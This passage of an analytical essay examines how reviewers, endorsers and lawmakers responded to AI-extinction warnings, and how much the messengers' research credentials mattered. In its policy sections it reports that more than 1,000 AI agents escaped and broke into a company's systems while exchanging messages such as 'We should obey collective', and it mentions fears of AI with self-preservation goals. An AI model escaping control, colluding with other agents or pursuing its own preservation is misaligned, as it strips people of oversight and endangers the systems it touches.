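| The argument | Adam Becker, The Atlantic | Makes no scientific case from evidence |
| The argument | Barnett and colleagues, Mechanize | Makes no predictions that could fail |
| The writing | Shakeel Hashim, Transformer | Right to warn, but a chore to read |
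| The writing | Grace Byron, Washington Post | A polemic with vague instructions |
| The writing | Stephen Marche, New York Times | Like listening to tiresome students on drugs |
| The authors | Gareth Watkins, New Statesman | Yudkowsky has made the world sillier |
| The remedy | Paul Wood, The Spectator | An important case for stopping |

Ten of the fifteen responses focus mainly on the argument and three on the writing. Only one, by Watkins, focuses mainly on the authors (about 7% of the total), and its best-known line is about Yudkowsky's influence on public life rather than his lack of a research record. Some of these classifications are debatable. Marche's comparison with Scientology insults the authors as much as their prose, and grouping his review with Watkins's would raise the share to 13%.

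Several other reviewers commented on the authors in passing. Becker wrote that they were earnest and not grifters, but wrong. Collier thought they had failed to update their beliefs. Byron called them experts on their subject but also compared them to "aggrieved patriarchs". These remarks concern motive, openness to evidence and manner, and a reviewer can distrust Yudkowsky on any of these grounds without considering whether he has ever trained a neural network.

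The count probably understates how often people dismissed the book because of who wrote it. An editor who considered the authors cranks could decline to commission a review, and a researcher who agreed would be unlikely to read 250 pages. The fifteen responses are also prominent ones, not a random sample. They show that people who took the book seriously enough to review it seldom based their arguments on credentials, but they don't show how many people ignored it because of its authors.

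### Reviewers who have worked on AI

Three of the fifteen responses came from people who have done research on AI or its progress. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who co-founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. Hanson, now an economist, did AI research at Lockheed and NASA in the 1980s and early 1990s. Barnett and his co-authors studied trends in machine learning before starting Mechanize. No one with a record like Hinton's wrote any of the fifteen.

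All three put the argument first, but so did seven of the other twelve, so it is more useful to compare which part of the argument they attacked. Hanson and Barnett's group both disputed the step from training to alien goals. Hanson doubts the claim that training gives people no way to predict what an AI will want later. He also doubts that humans must exert all their influence early, because they might have a long period in which to observe AIs and reward good behaviour. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the book never claims training predicts nothing, and that rewards would stop mattering once an AI was far beyond human ability. The first reply is fair, but the second only restates the disagreement about how sharply abilities will jump.

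Policy writers were more interested in what people would do in the meantime. Kraus discussed regulators, laboratory security and public alarm, and Hashim whether policymakers would accept the treaty. General journalists wrote more about tone and plausibility. Each group concentrated on what it knew, which was sensible because no single field can settle the book's question. As a result, a reader who consulted only machine-learning researchers would have heard little about whether the remedy could work.

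Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the book but disagrees strongly with Yudkowsky. Shear thinks building a superintelligence and pointing it at a fixed goal would be like setting off a bomb, so the answer must be a system whose goals are stable but not fixed. He admits that such a system is hard to specify, and he thinks Yudkowsky's mistake is subtle enough that anyone who finds it obvious should not be building AI.

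Yudkowsky replied that if Shear could write down formally how such a system worked, he could show formally how it would fail. Janus, a pseudonymous writer known for long experiments with language models, objected that this assumes a system nobody can describe formally is unlikely to turn out well. Janus had once found that assumption reasonable but changed position over several years, mostly because of how real models behaved. Of all the reactions, this exchange comes closest to a dispute about technical experience. Yudkowsky wants a proof or a mechanism, while Janus relies on familiarity with models that is hard to pass on to others. Janus conceded that nobody fully understands why Yudkowsky is wrong, if he is, so a listener has to choose between them without much of an argument from Janus or much recent evidence from Yudkowsky.

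### What the endorsers endorsed

The publisher's description of the book opens with the hundreds of AI luminaries who warned in 2023 of extinction, and calls the book's authors "two of the field's earliest researchers". Penguin's page for the book mentions Soares's time at Microsoft and Google, and his technical and semi-technical writing on alignment. All of this is accurate if "the field" means alignment rather than machine learning.

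The website's collection, *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains endorsements from 23 people. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; George Church, a geneticist at Harvard; and the actors Stephen Fry and Mark Ruffalo. Two are computer science professors, neither of whom wrote that superintelligence would kill everyone. Bart Selman of Cornell, who has spent his career in AI, called the book essential reading and an important starting point for discussion. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas, a theorist who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted everyone who cares about the future to read it and debate its ideas.

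Some of the book's endorsers publicly doubted that AI would cause human extinction. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, praised the proposals for guardrails but wrote that he was sceptical of extinction on the current path, though his doubt might be a failure of imagination. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the book sober and the risks very real. A commenter on *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* pointed out that Schneier had written in 2023, two days after signing the one-sentence extinction statement, that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

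Bengio was the most valuable name for this purpose. Mowshowitz quotes him from the book's website as writing that "exploring these possibilities helps surface critical risks and questions" that "we cannot collectively afford to overlook". He endorses discussing the possibilities and considers some of the risks critical, but he does not say that the argument is sound or that extinction is likely, and he gives no opinion on the treaty.

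Two weeks after the book came out, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported Bengio's fear that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by making machines with "preservation goals" of their own. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio calls it an indisputable fact that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend. That is very close to the book's claim about training, and it endorses that claim more strongly than his sentence on the website does.

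But Yoshua Bengio, the scientist whose name adds the most credibility to the book, disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the remedy. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* describes the "Scientist AI" that his nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build, which would be unable to act on its own. If it works at very high levels of ability, a machine could be superhuman at answering questions without pursuing long-term goals, and one of the premises Piper found undefended is false. MIRI would expect the effort to fail, or the system to be too weak to matter.

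An endorsement from someone like Bengio can get people to listen to advocates they would otherwise dismiss. A senator's aide who would have thrown the book away may now read the first chapter, and that is enough for claims the aide can check. For claims the aide can't check, the endorsement helps only if it covers them, and Bengio's doesn't cover a probability above 90%.

An expert's praise on a book cover is also weaker evidence than the same opinion from an expert chosen in advance, because publishers print only the favorable responses. If a publisher sent a manuscript to 200 eminent people and only one in ten liked it, the cover could still carry 20 enthusiastic quotations, and readers would see none of the 180 refusals.

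In MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the staff member who handed out advance copies reported that many members of the US legislative and executive branches, and their aides, declined to comment in public, often after praising the book in private. The private praise may have been politeness, but if it was sincere, these people were worried less about whether the book was right than about being seen to agree with it. Hashim also noticed the glowing testimonials, but they did not change his verdict that the book was hard to read.

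### Four calls to stop and how they differ

Other public calls to halt AI came before and after the book, and people with strong research records signed some of them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, and a week later he argued in Time magazine that a pause was not enough. In October 2025, five weeks after the book appeared, the same institute published the statement on superintelligence that Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed.

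| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Time article, March 2023 | The book, September 2025 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading names | Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk | Yudkowsky alone | Yudkowsky and Soares | Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
| Danger | Several, including loss of control of civilisation | Everyone on Earth dies | Everyone on Earth dies | Several, up to extinction |
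| What would stop | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | All large training runs | Research that could lead to superintelligence | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely | No fixed end | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Enforcement | A government moratorium if laboratories refused | Chip tracking and, if necessary, air strikes | Chip monitoring and, if necessary, air strikes | Not specified |

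The open letter and Yudkowsky's Time article came out in nearly the same week in March 2023, so the news climate was the same for both. They had different backers, but they also differed in almost every other way. People who preferred the letter might have been impressed by Bengio's name, or might have thought a six-month pause reasonable and bombing a foreign data centre insane. Much of the argument about the article concerned the air strikes, and Yudkowsky had to explain afterwards that he was not proposing a nuclear attack. Hinton would also have had to explain that paragraph if he had written it.

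The letter drew attacks despite its distinguished signatories. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), it gathered over 30,000 signatures and considerable press coverage, but provoked deeply felt criticism from many people who work on AI policy. The paper describes the dispute as an early conflict of identity between people most concerned about AI's existing social harms and those most concerned about future risks. The critics included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team and had machine-learning records of their own. They objected that the letter dwelt on imagined future systems instead of the harm companies were already doing. A reader who had sorted everyone into those two camps would have judged Bengio by his camp and given little weight to his Turing Award.

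The book and the October statement make a better comparison. They appeared within five weeks of each other, and both call for a ban on superintelligence. More than 100,000 people eventually signed the statement, including political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. But the core of the statement is a single sentence that does not mention bombing, and signing it takes a minute. It also sets conditions for lifting the ban, so it can appeal to someone who expects engineers to make superintelligence safe by 2035. Bengio signed the statement but wrote only a guarded sentence about the book. He may have been wary of the book's authors, or he may have agreed more with the statement.

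In his review of the book, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a split between MIRI and more moderate campaigners over how to word their warnings. Each side thinks its honest opinion is also the better publicity. The moderates expect caution to keep universities, companies and governments listening. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might act on a plain warning. When Albergotti (2025) asked about this for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Yudkowsky said that some people might be put off, but that someone had to say what was happening and see how the world responded.

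Piper reports that Yudkowsky finds the moderates unpersuasive because their proposals don't match their fear. They warn that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits, so a listener could reasonably doubt that they mean what they say. If he is right, proposing an extreme remedy can make a speaker more credible by making them seem sincere, though it may also make them seem less competent. Piper did not know which side was right about public opinion, and nobody has tested the question by giving the same speaker both messages.

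### Alexander and Pinker

In autumn 2026 two famous writers who had no record of machine-learning work argued in public about the danger of AI. Alexander is a psychiatrist and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI kills everyone in one version of the ending. Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard who has called such scenarios preposterous for years. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September because he was annoyed by Pinker's social media posts.

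In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) refused a formal debate, arguing that such debates reward quick put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander had accused him of spreading the idea that people fear AI because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because they live unconventionally. Pinker said he had never called Alexander names and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, a distinction which implies that neither man's credentials should matter.

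Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker complaining that discussions of the threat from AI were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and several other fields. The complaint is about expertise, and it counts Pinker's own subject, cognitive psychology, among the relevant fields. It resembles Ballantyne's point that some questions need several fields, although Pinker used it only against the people who were worried. He also linked the discussions to bad habits of reasoning in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and remarked on their shared membership.

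His main argument is that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He thinks people who imagine an all-powerful superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can go up forever.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, bases part of his answer on psychology, Pinker's own field. Psychologists have found that rats that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and similar patterns appear in primates and birds. AI models show much the same pattern, with newer ones better at translation, poetry and forecasting all at once. Alexander says he is relying only on the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and on the expectation that later models will keep improving until they pass human ability.

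Alexander relies most heavily, though, on Pinker's forecasting record. In 2022, when language models failed at simple sums about trophies on a table, Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sums, and by the time Alexander wrote, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This is good evidence that Pinker underestimates what AI will be able to do, but much weaker evidence that he is wrong about whether a capable AI would kill anyone, because none of those forecasts were about that question.

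Alexander turned to AI experts nine days later, in a different argument. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) is his reply to people who think companies invented the danger to sell products or obtain helpful regulation. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also points to Hinton and Bengio. (The figure is close to the top of the range that the 2023 survey found with different wordings, so it may not reflect a rise in concern.)

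Alexander uses the survey carefully to argue that the warning is not a sales trick. If it were, people with nothing to sell should be less worried, and they aren't. The survey doesn't support his own probability nearly as well. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, and a researcher who answered 10% disagrees with that estimate.

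Pinker's reply of 23 November opens by challenging Alexander about forecasts in return. The most likely year in *AI 2027* was 2027, then about six weeks away, although Pinker acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard written in the novelist's voice, quotes Pinker's description of such probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Robbins awards Pinker the win by two and a half points to one, but complains that both men already agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

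The philosopher Dan Williams, who counts Pinker among the responsible sceptics, relies less on experts than Alexander does. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he cites AI pioneers and people with good forecasting records as a reason not to dismiss the idea of imminent superintelligence. He notes, for example, that superforecasters in 2022 gave an AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. That was a worse forecast than Yudkowsky's 16% or Christiano's 8%. Williams then assesses the speed and scale of change on the merits, and remains sceptical of both. But he thinks sceptics must allow that they could be wrong, and that societies should give this possibility heavy weight when deciding what to do.

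## How lawmakers respond to advocates without a research record

Lawmakers learn about AI mainly from meetings and hearings, where they have to decide whom to believe before they know much about the subject. The senior House Democrat who dismissed Coxon in September 2026 told Solender that a special committee on AI would be welcome because it could "do that work for me", sparing the member's staff from learning about the technology. Lawmakers in that position can hardly judge a technical argument, so one might expect them to rely heavily on credentials.

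### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, the campaign group that Leahy joined in 2026, has published the largest first-hand account. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave between September 2024 and February 2026. She is an economist by training and leads the group's work with British parliamentarians. She spoke to parliamentarians themselves in 126 of them and only to their staff in the other 14. About 42% of the sample sat in the House of Commons, 35% in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

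ControlAI asked each lawmaker to support a short public statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI. When it first showed the text to some staffers and MPs, they told ControlAI's García Martínez that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." At times she thought they were right, but by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement.

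The first ten or so supporters in Parliament were the hardest to win, because ControlAI had no contacts there and early supporters felt they were taking a risk. The number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50 as ControlAI gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. García Martínez found that a lawmaker's party made little difference to how a meeting went. Personal factors mattered more, such as a background in computer science or a child who worked in technology.

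On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author later counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. They report that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign backed it after a meeting. They also compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate bill, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, or 45 a year. ControlAI won over 94 a year if its campaign began in December 2024, as lgonza says, or 75 a year if it began with García Martínez's first briefings in September 2024. Either rate is impressive for a campaign with about three full-time staff.

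Some supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

### Borrowed authority

The campaign statement opens by citing a call from "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The campaign is relying on these experts' authority, as MIRI does when it quotes the 2023 statement. García Martínez is open about this, writing that "I certainly don't know more than they do", and she didn't want to change their message.

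Citing experts helps lawmakers as well as campaigners. The statement's opening sentence only reports what others have said, so it is true whether or not the person signing thinks AI could cause extinction. If a local newspaper asks a backbench MP why she signed something so alarming, she can reply that Nobel laureates said it first. This makes signing safer, but the signature is then weaker evidence of what she believes.

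The experts' authority supports only part of the statement. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce binding regulation, but neither claim appears in the one-sentence statement those experts signed in 2023. As supporters learned more, ControlAI turned the conversation to banning superintelligence, arguing that nobody can develop it safely. Hinton and Bengio have backed a conditional ban, but some of the chief executives who signed in 2023 run companies that are trying to build superintelligence. A lawmaker who supported a ban because those executives had warned of extinction would have misunderstood their position.

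ControlAI's experience shows that an economist can get lawmakers to meet with her and sign a statement, but not that she could have done so without Hinton. ControlAI could have tested this by showing half the lawmakers a version of the statement without its first sentence and comparing how many in each group signed.

Later in the campaign, lawmakers often relied on the authority of other politicians. García Martínez says that MPs found it easier to get involved once they saw colleagues they trusted doing so. Those colleagues mostly had no research record either. A Conservative peer who hears about superintelligence from another Conservative peer may be reassured that the subject is respectable, even though neither understands how neural networks learn.

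García Martínez also advises advocates to tell lawmakers when a question is outside their expertise and how certain they are of each claim. She thinks sounding confident can count against a speaker in Parliament, where so many people are trying to sell something. If she's right, advocates can earn some trust by admitting the limits of their knowledge and may lose some by flatly predicting doom. But her 140 briefings gave her practice in talking to lawmakers, not machine-learning specialists, so in Collins's terms they would not have kept her technical understanding up to date.

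### What the success rate leaves open

All these figures come from ControlAI or people with ties to it. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclose the conflict of interest and invite criticism. The list of supporters is public, so outsiders can easily check how many there are, but they can't check what happened in the meetings.

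The 48.5% success rate also leaves out everyone who refused to meet. According to Andrea (2026) of ControlAI, the group began with cold outreach to all British lawmakers. lgonza estimates that its 125 supporters make up about 8.9% of parliamentarians, which implies a total of around 1,400. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then, so well over a thousand parliamentarians had never had one. Some were surely just busy, but others may have looked up ControlAI, seen campaigners instead of scientists, and deleted the email. The success rate would not reflect that lack of credibility.

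The briefings did not produce all the support. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings won a new supporter, they account for roughly 78 people, and the other 47 or so must have signed in some other way. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails to British politicians through ControlAI's website, and lgonza estimates that these brought in between five and ten signatures. An MP who signs because many constituents wrote in may not care who wrote the briefing.

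García Martínez mentions two other developments that helped: AI tools for making fake sexual images, which led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate, and the visible speed of AI progress. Support might have grown during those months regardless of who approached parliamentarians.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody with a strong research record ran the same campaign for comparison. If Bengio had given the 140 briefings, the share of lawmakers who signed might have been 50% or 80%. ControlAI employs people with technical research experience, so it could send one of them to a random half of its meetings and someone like García Martínez to the rest. With 70 meetings of each kind, it could reliably detect a difference in signing rates only if it were about 24 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 meetings of each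 kind, and by March 2026 ControlAI had briefed only 279 lawmakers in all the countries where it works.

Success with backbenchers may also be poor evidence of how ministers respond. lgonza found at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The gap could reflect a low opinion of the campaigners, but ministers also want the companies' investment, and ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers.

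### Who gets invited to speak

Parliamentary hearings are another sign of whom lawmakers take seriously. ControlAI says its work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Andrea and a colleague testified, as did Leahy, MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, a machine-learning professor. Most of these people are known mainly as advocates, though Leahy has built language models and Tegmark, a physicist, has published research on neural networks. If Canadian lawmakers give less weight to advocates without a research record, they were still willing to hear Bourgon. But an invitation shows only that a committee wanted to hear someone, and some of the witnesses came from a group that had pressed for these hearings.

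*Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders would hold a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September, with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. His letter of invitation promised "some of the leading experts in the world". *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Afterwards, Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026).

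Sanders wanted to attract colleagues who might not share his views, and inviting a Nobel laureate is a good way to do that. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares was on the list of speakers. Their absence shows little, because there was only one hour and three speakers.

American lawmakers don't require AI witnesses to have a deep-learning record. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on the AI race with China, and House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) lists three witnesses: two former deputy national security advisers and the chief economist of a think tank. The hearing was about China, though, and a former security adviser has a record of work on China.

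Cotra is the most interesting of Sanders's three speakers because her work had changed. She had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy, known for long essays on AI risk and for a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the world. Machine-learning researchers had ranked her essay near the bottom in the 2022 pilot study. Four years later she was one of the independent researchers investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi and Stan both introduce her through that investigation and don't mention the essays.

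Cotra had been writing about the danger for years, but by September 2026 she could also tell senators what had happened in a case they had read about in the newspapers. This kind of standing doesn't require prizes or having built a leading model, and she gained it in weeks, while Hinton's took decades. Investigating the incident was technical work, and it produced the kind of empirical results that participants in the pilot had asked for.

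Cotra's case suggests that some listeners discount speculation more than the person speculating. The same senators might be more receptive to Soares if he brought findings from an investigation. But this is only one invitation, and the break-in had increased demand for every expert on AI risk, so Sanders might well have invited Cotra based on her essays alone.

### From a press-room joke to a bill

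Washington's response to warnings of human extinction from AI changed a great deal in three and a half years. At a White House press briefing in late March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted Yudkowsky's new Time article, in which he predicted that everyone on Earth would die, and asked for the administration's view. Reporters laughed. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, joked about Doocy's delivery and then said that the government had a process for dealing with AI risks.

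By June 2025 some members of Congress were raising AI risk themselves. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an AI policy group, told a House committee that America was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence (Beall, 2025). According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda told him that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face". Beall has no deep-learning record, but Tokuda accepted his testimony. It probably helped that he had worked at the Pentagon and that he presented superintelligence as a national security issue to a committee studying China.

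In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and recommended it, complaining that AI companies were not focused on the problem in its title. MIRI's supporters were delighted. Sherman had first raised the dangers of AI in a 2005 speech to graduates, according to Office of Rep. Brad Sherman's *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), so the book gave him a way to publicize a concern he already had.

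Later in 2026 a group of lawmakers met experts and industry leaders to talk about AI. Newsday reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". According to the account republished by the Office of Rep. Min, many of those present were worried by what Anthropic had disclosed about its Mythos model, which the company was limiting to selected customers because it appeared able to break into major institutions.

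On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition, read literally, might cover models already on sale. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

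This is stricter than MIRI's own proposal in one respect, since MIRI does not want a permanent halt. It also went too far for some campaigners. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as wanting "a more measured approach". Here a senator asked for more than these campaigners did, although moderate campaigners often assume that politicians will listen only to cautious proposals. He is only one of a hundred senators, however, and an unusually radical one.

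### Messengers, incidents and voters

Lawmakers gave different reasons at each stage.

| Date | What happened | What the lawmakers pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Tokuda calls superintelligence an existential threat | Testimony by a former Pentagon official |
| January 2026 | Sherman recommends the book | The book itself |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce their bill | Escaped AI agents and companies' own admissions |
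| 15 September 2026 | Report of a letter in which two senators demand a vote on AI testing | Escaped AI agents |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar publish their bill | The same, with endorsements from AI company staff |

The 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, names no outside expert. It cites the escape of more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents and quotes messages investigators found between them, including "We should obey collective". Sanders and Casar also accuse Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of failing to back up promises each had made to stop or pause if its technology became too dangerous. A company damages itself by admitting it has lost control of its product, so listeners can take the admission seriously without judging anyone's research record.

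Coxon resigned five days after Sanders announced the bill, so he can't have inspired it. But his letter helped Sanders promote it. Sanders pointed to Coxon's post when inviting senators to the briefing with Hinton.

The two senators in the table were Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their letter, in which they argued that the incidents "have removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could wreak havoc on computer systems. A year earlier, they had introduced their bill to set up a federal programme to test AI systems, so the incidents gave them a better argument for something they already wanted.

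Voters mattered too, with elections due in November. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that likely presidential candidates had been hurrying to publish plans for AI. He also cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year before. A politician can respond to both this concern and the fear of extinction by promising to restrain the same companies. Sanders, who has attacked large corporations throughout his career, told Cappelletti, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" so he evidently did not think voters needed to hear it from a scientist.

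Of the three causes, the incidents are the best-supported trigger for September's activity, because they came first and lawmakers of both parties named them. But stated reasons are not always the real ones. A senator who privately found Yudkowsky's book convincing might still prefer to cite a break-in because colleagues would take it seriously, which would suggest that the senator expected them to discount Yudkowsky.

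The incidents also can't explain why lawmakers drew such different conclusions from them. In their letter, Hawley and Blumenthal treat the break-ins largely as a threat to computer systems and propose testing. Sanders and Casar looked at the same events and proposed to ban a kind of AI that does not yet exist. The case for that ban depends on a further argument, that a much more capable system would do the same thing and could not be stopped. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been making that argument for two decades, and Hinton and Bengio had since made versions of it that more people were willing to hear. Politicians probably got the idea from advocates and wanted it because of the incidents.

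When the bill needed public support, its sponsors again relied on other people's authority, this time that of AI company employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, gave statements. Scholz said that on the current path an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome", which is close to what MIRI says. Few senators will have heard of either man, but they can tell from his employer that he has seen the technology firsthand.

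### The opposing view in Washington

President Donald Trump rejected the warning regardless of who gave it. In a post on 14 September, which Solender quotes, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but it could equally be a reason to believe them, because people seldom invent dangers when the resulting regulation could put them out of business. Cappelletti notes that Trump's position put him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had all called for more oversight. The heads of three leading AI companies could not persuade Trump, so Soares's lack of publications is unlikely to explain why he failed to.

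Trump's main argument was about China. At the United Nations he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said whoever wins superintelligence wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". A lawmaker who thought China would carry on while America paused could accept everything Hinton says about the danger and still agree with Trump and Johnson. Casar and Sanders answer that their bill would commit the United States to seeking an international ban, which Sanders compares to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. That dispute is about diplomacy and verification, so votes against the bill would not show that lawmakers distrusted the people who warned them.

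By the end of September, the alarm had led to little action. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. The same day, Trump appeared with technology executives at the White House, and Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Trump later softened his tone a little, and in early November Reuters reported that he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China.

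### Clarke and Eddy's criteria for judging a warning

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who both worked on security at the White House, study disasters that someone predicted but the authorities failed to prevent, including the flooding of New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They use these cases to develop criteria for spotting the next neglected warning, then apply the criteria to several people who were warning of future dangers, including Yudkowsky.

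Clarke and Eddy look at the warning, the decision-makers who receive it, the person who gives it and the critics who reject it. The people whose warnings had proved right were usually proven technical experts who worked from data and questioned what their colleagues took for granted. They were also often anxious and off-putting, and felt personally responsible for preventing the disaster. Decision-makers tended to ignore them when the predicted event sounded outlandish or had never happened before, which Clarke and Eddy call "initial occurrence syndrome". Critics often had a professional stake in being right, or said the problem could wait.

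Yudkowsky fits much of this description. He questions accepted opinion, feels responsible for the outcome and puts many people off, and human extinction would clearly be unprecedented. He does worse on technical expertise and data, at least if the field is machine learning, because his case rests mostly on general principles. Hinton does much better on expertise, but so does LeCun, a critic whose career in AI gives him the kind of stake that Clarke and Eddy tell readers to look for.

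Among the criteria, expertise and data are reasons to think that a warning is right, while an outlandish prediction or an abrasive manner is only a reason why people might ignore it even if it is right. A senator's aide could therefore make a long list of the criteria that Yudkowsky meets and still learn very little about whether AI will kill anyone.

Clarke and Eddy also chose their past cases from warnings that came true. Whether anxiety or an off-putting manner is a good sign depends on how common these traits are among people who predicted disasters that never came. If they are equally common in both groups, an official should ignore them. Most lawmakers have met plenty of anxious, insistent people who turned out to be wrong, so they have some reason to be wary of such people. The criteria are more useful for catching bad reasons to dismiss someone. For example, an aide should not throw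 away Soares's memo just because he is strange or because nothing like what it describes has ever happened.
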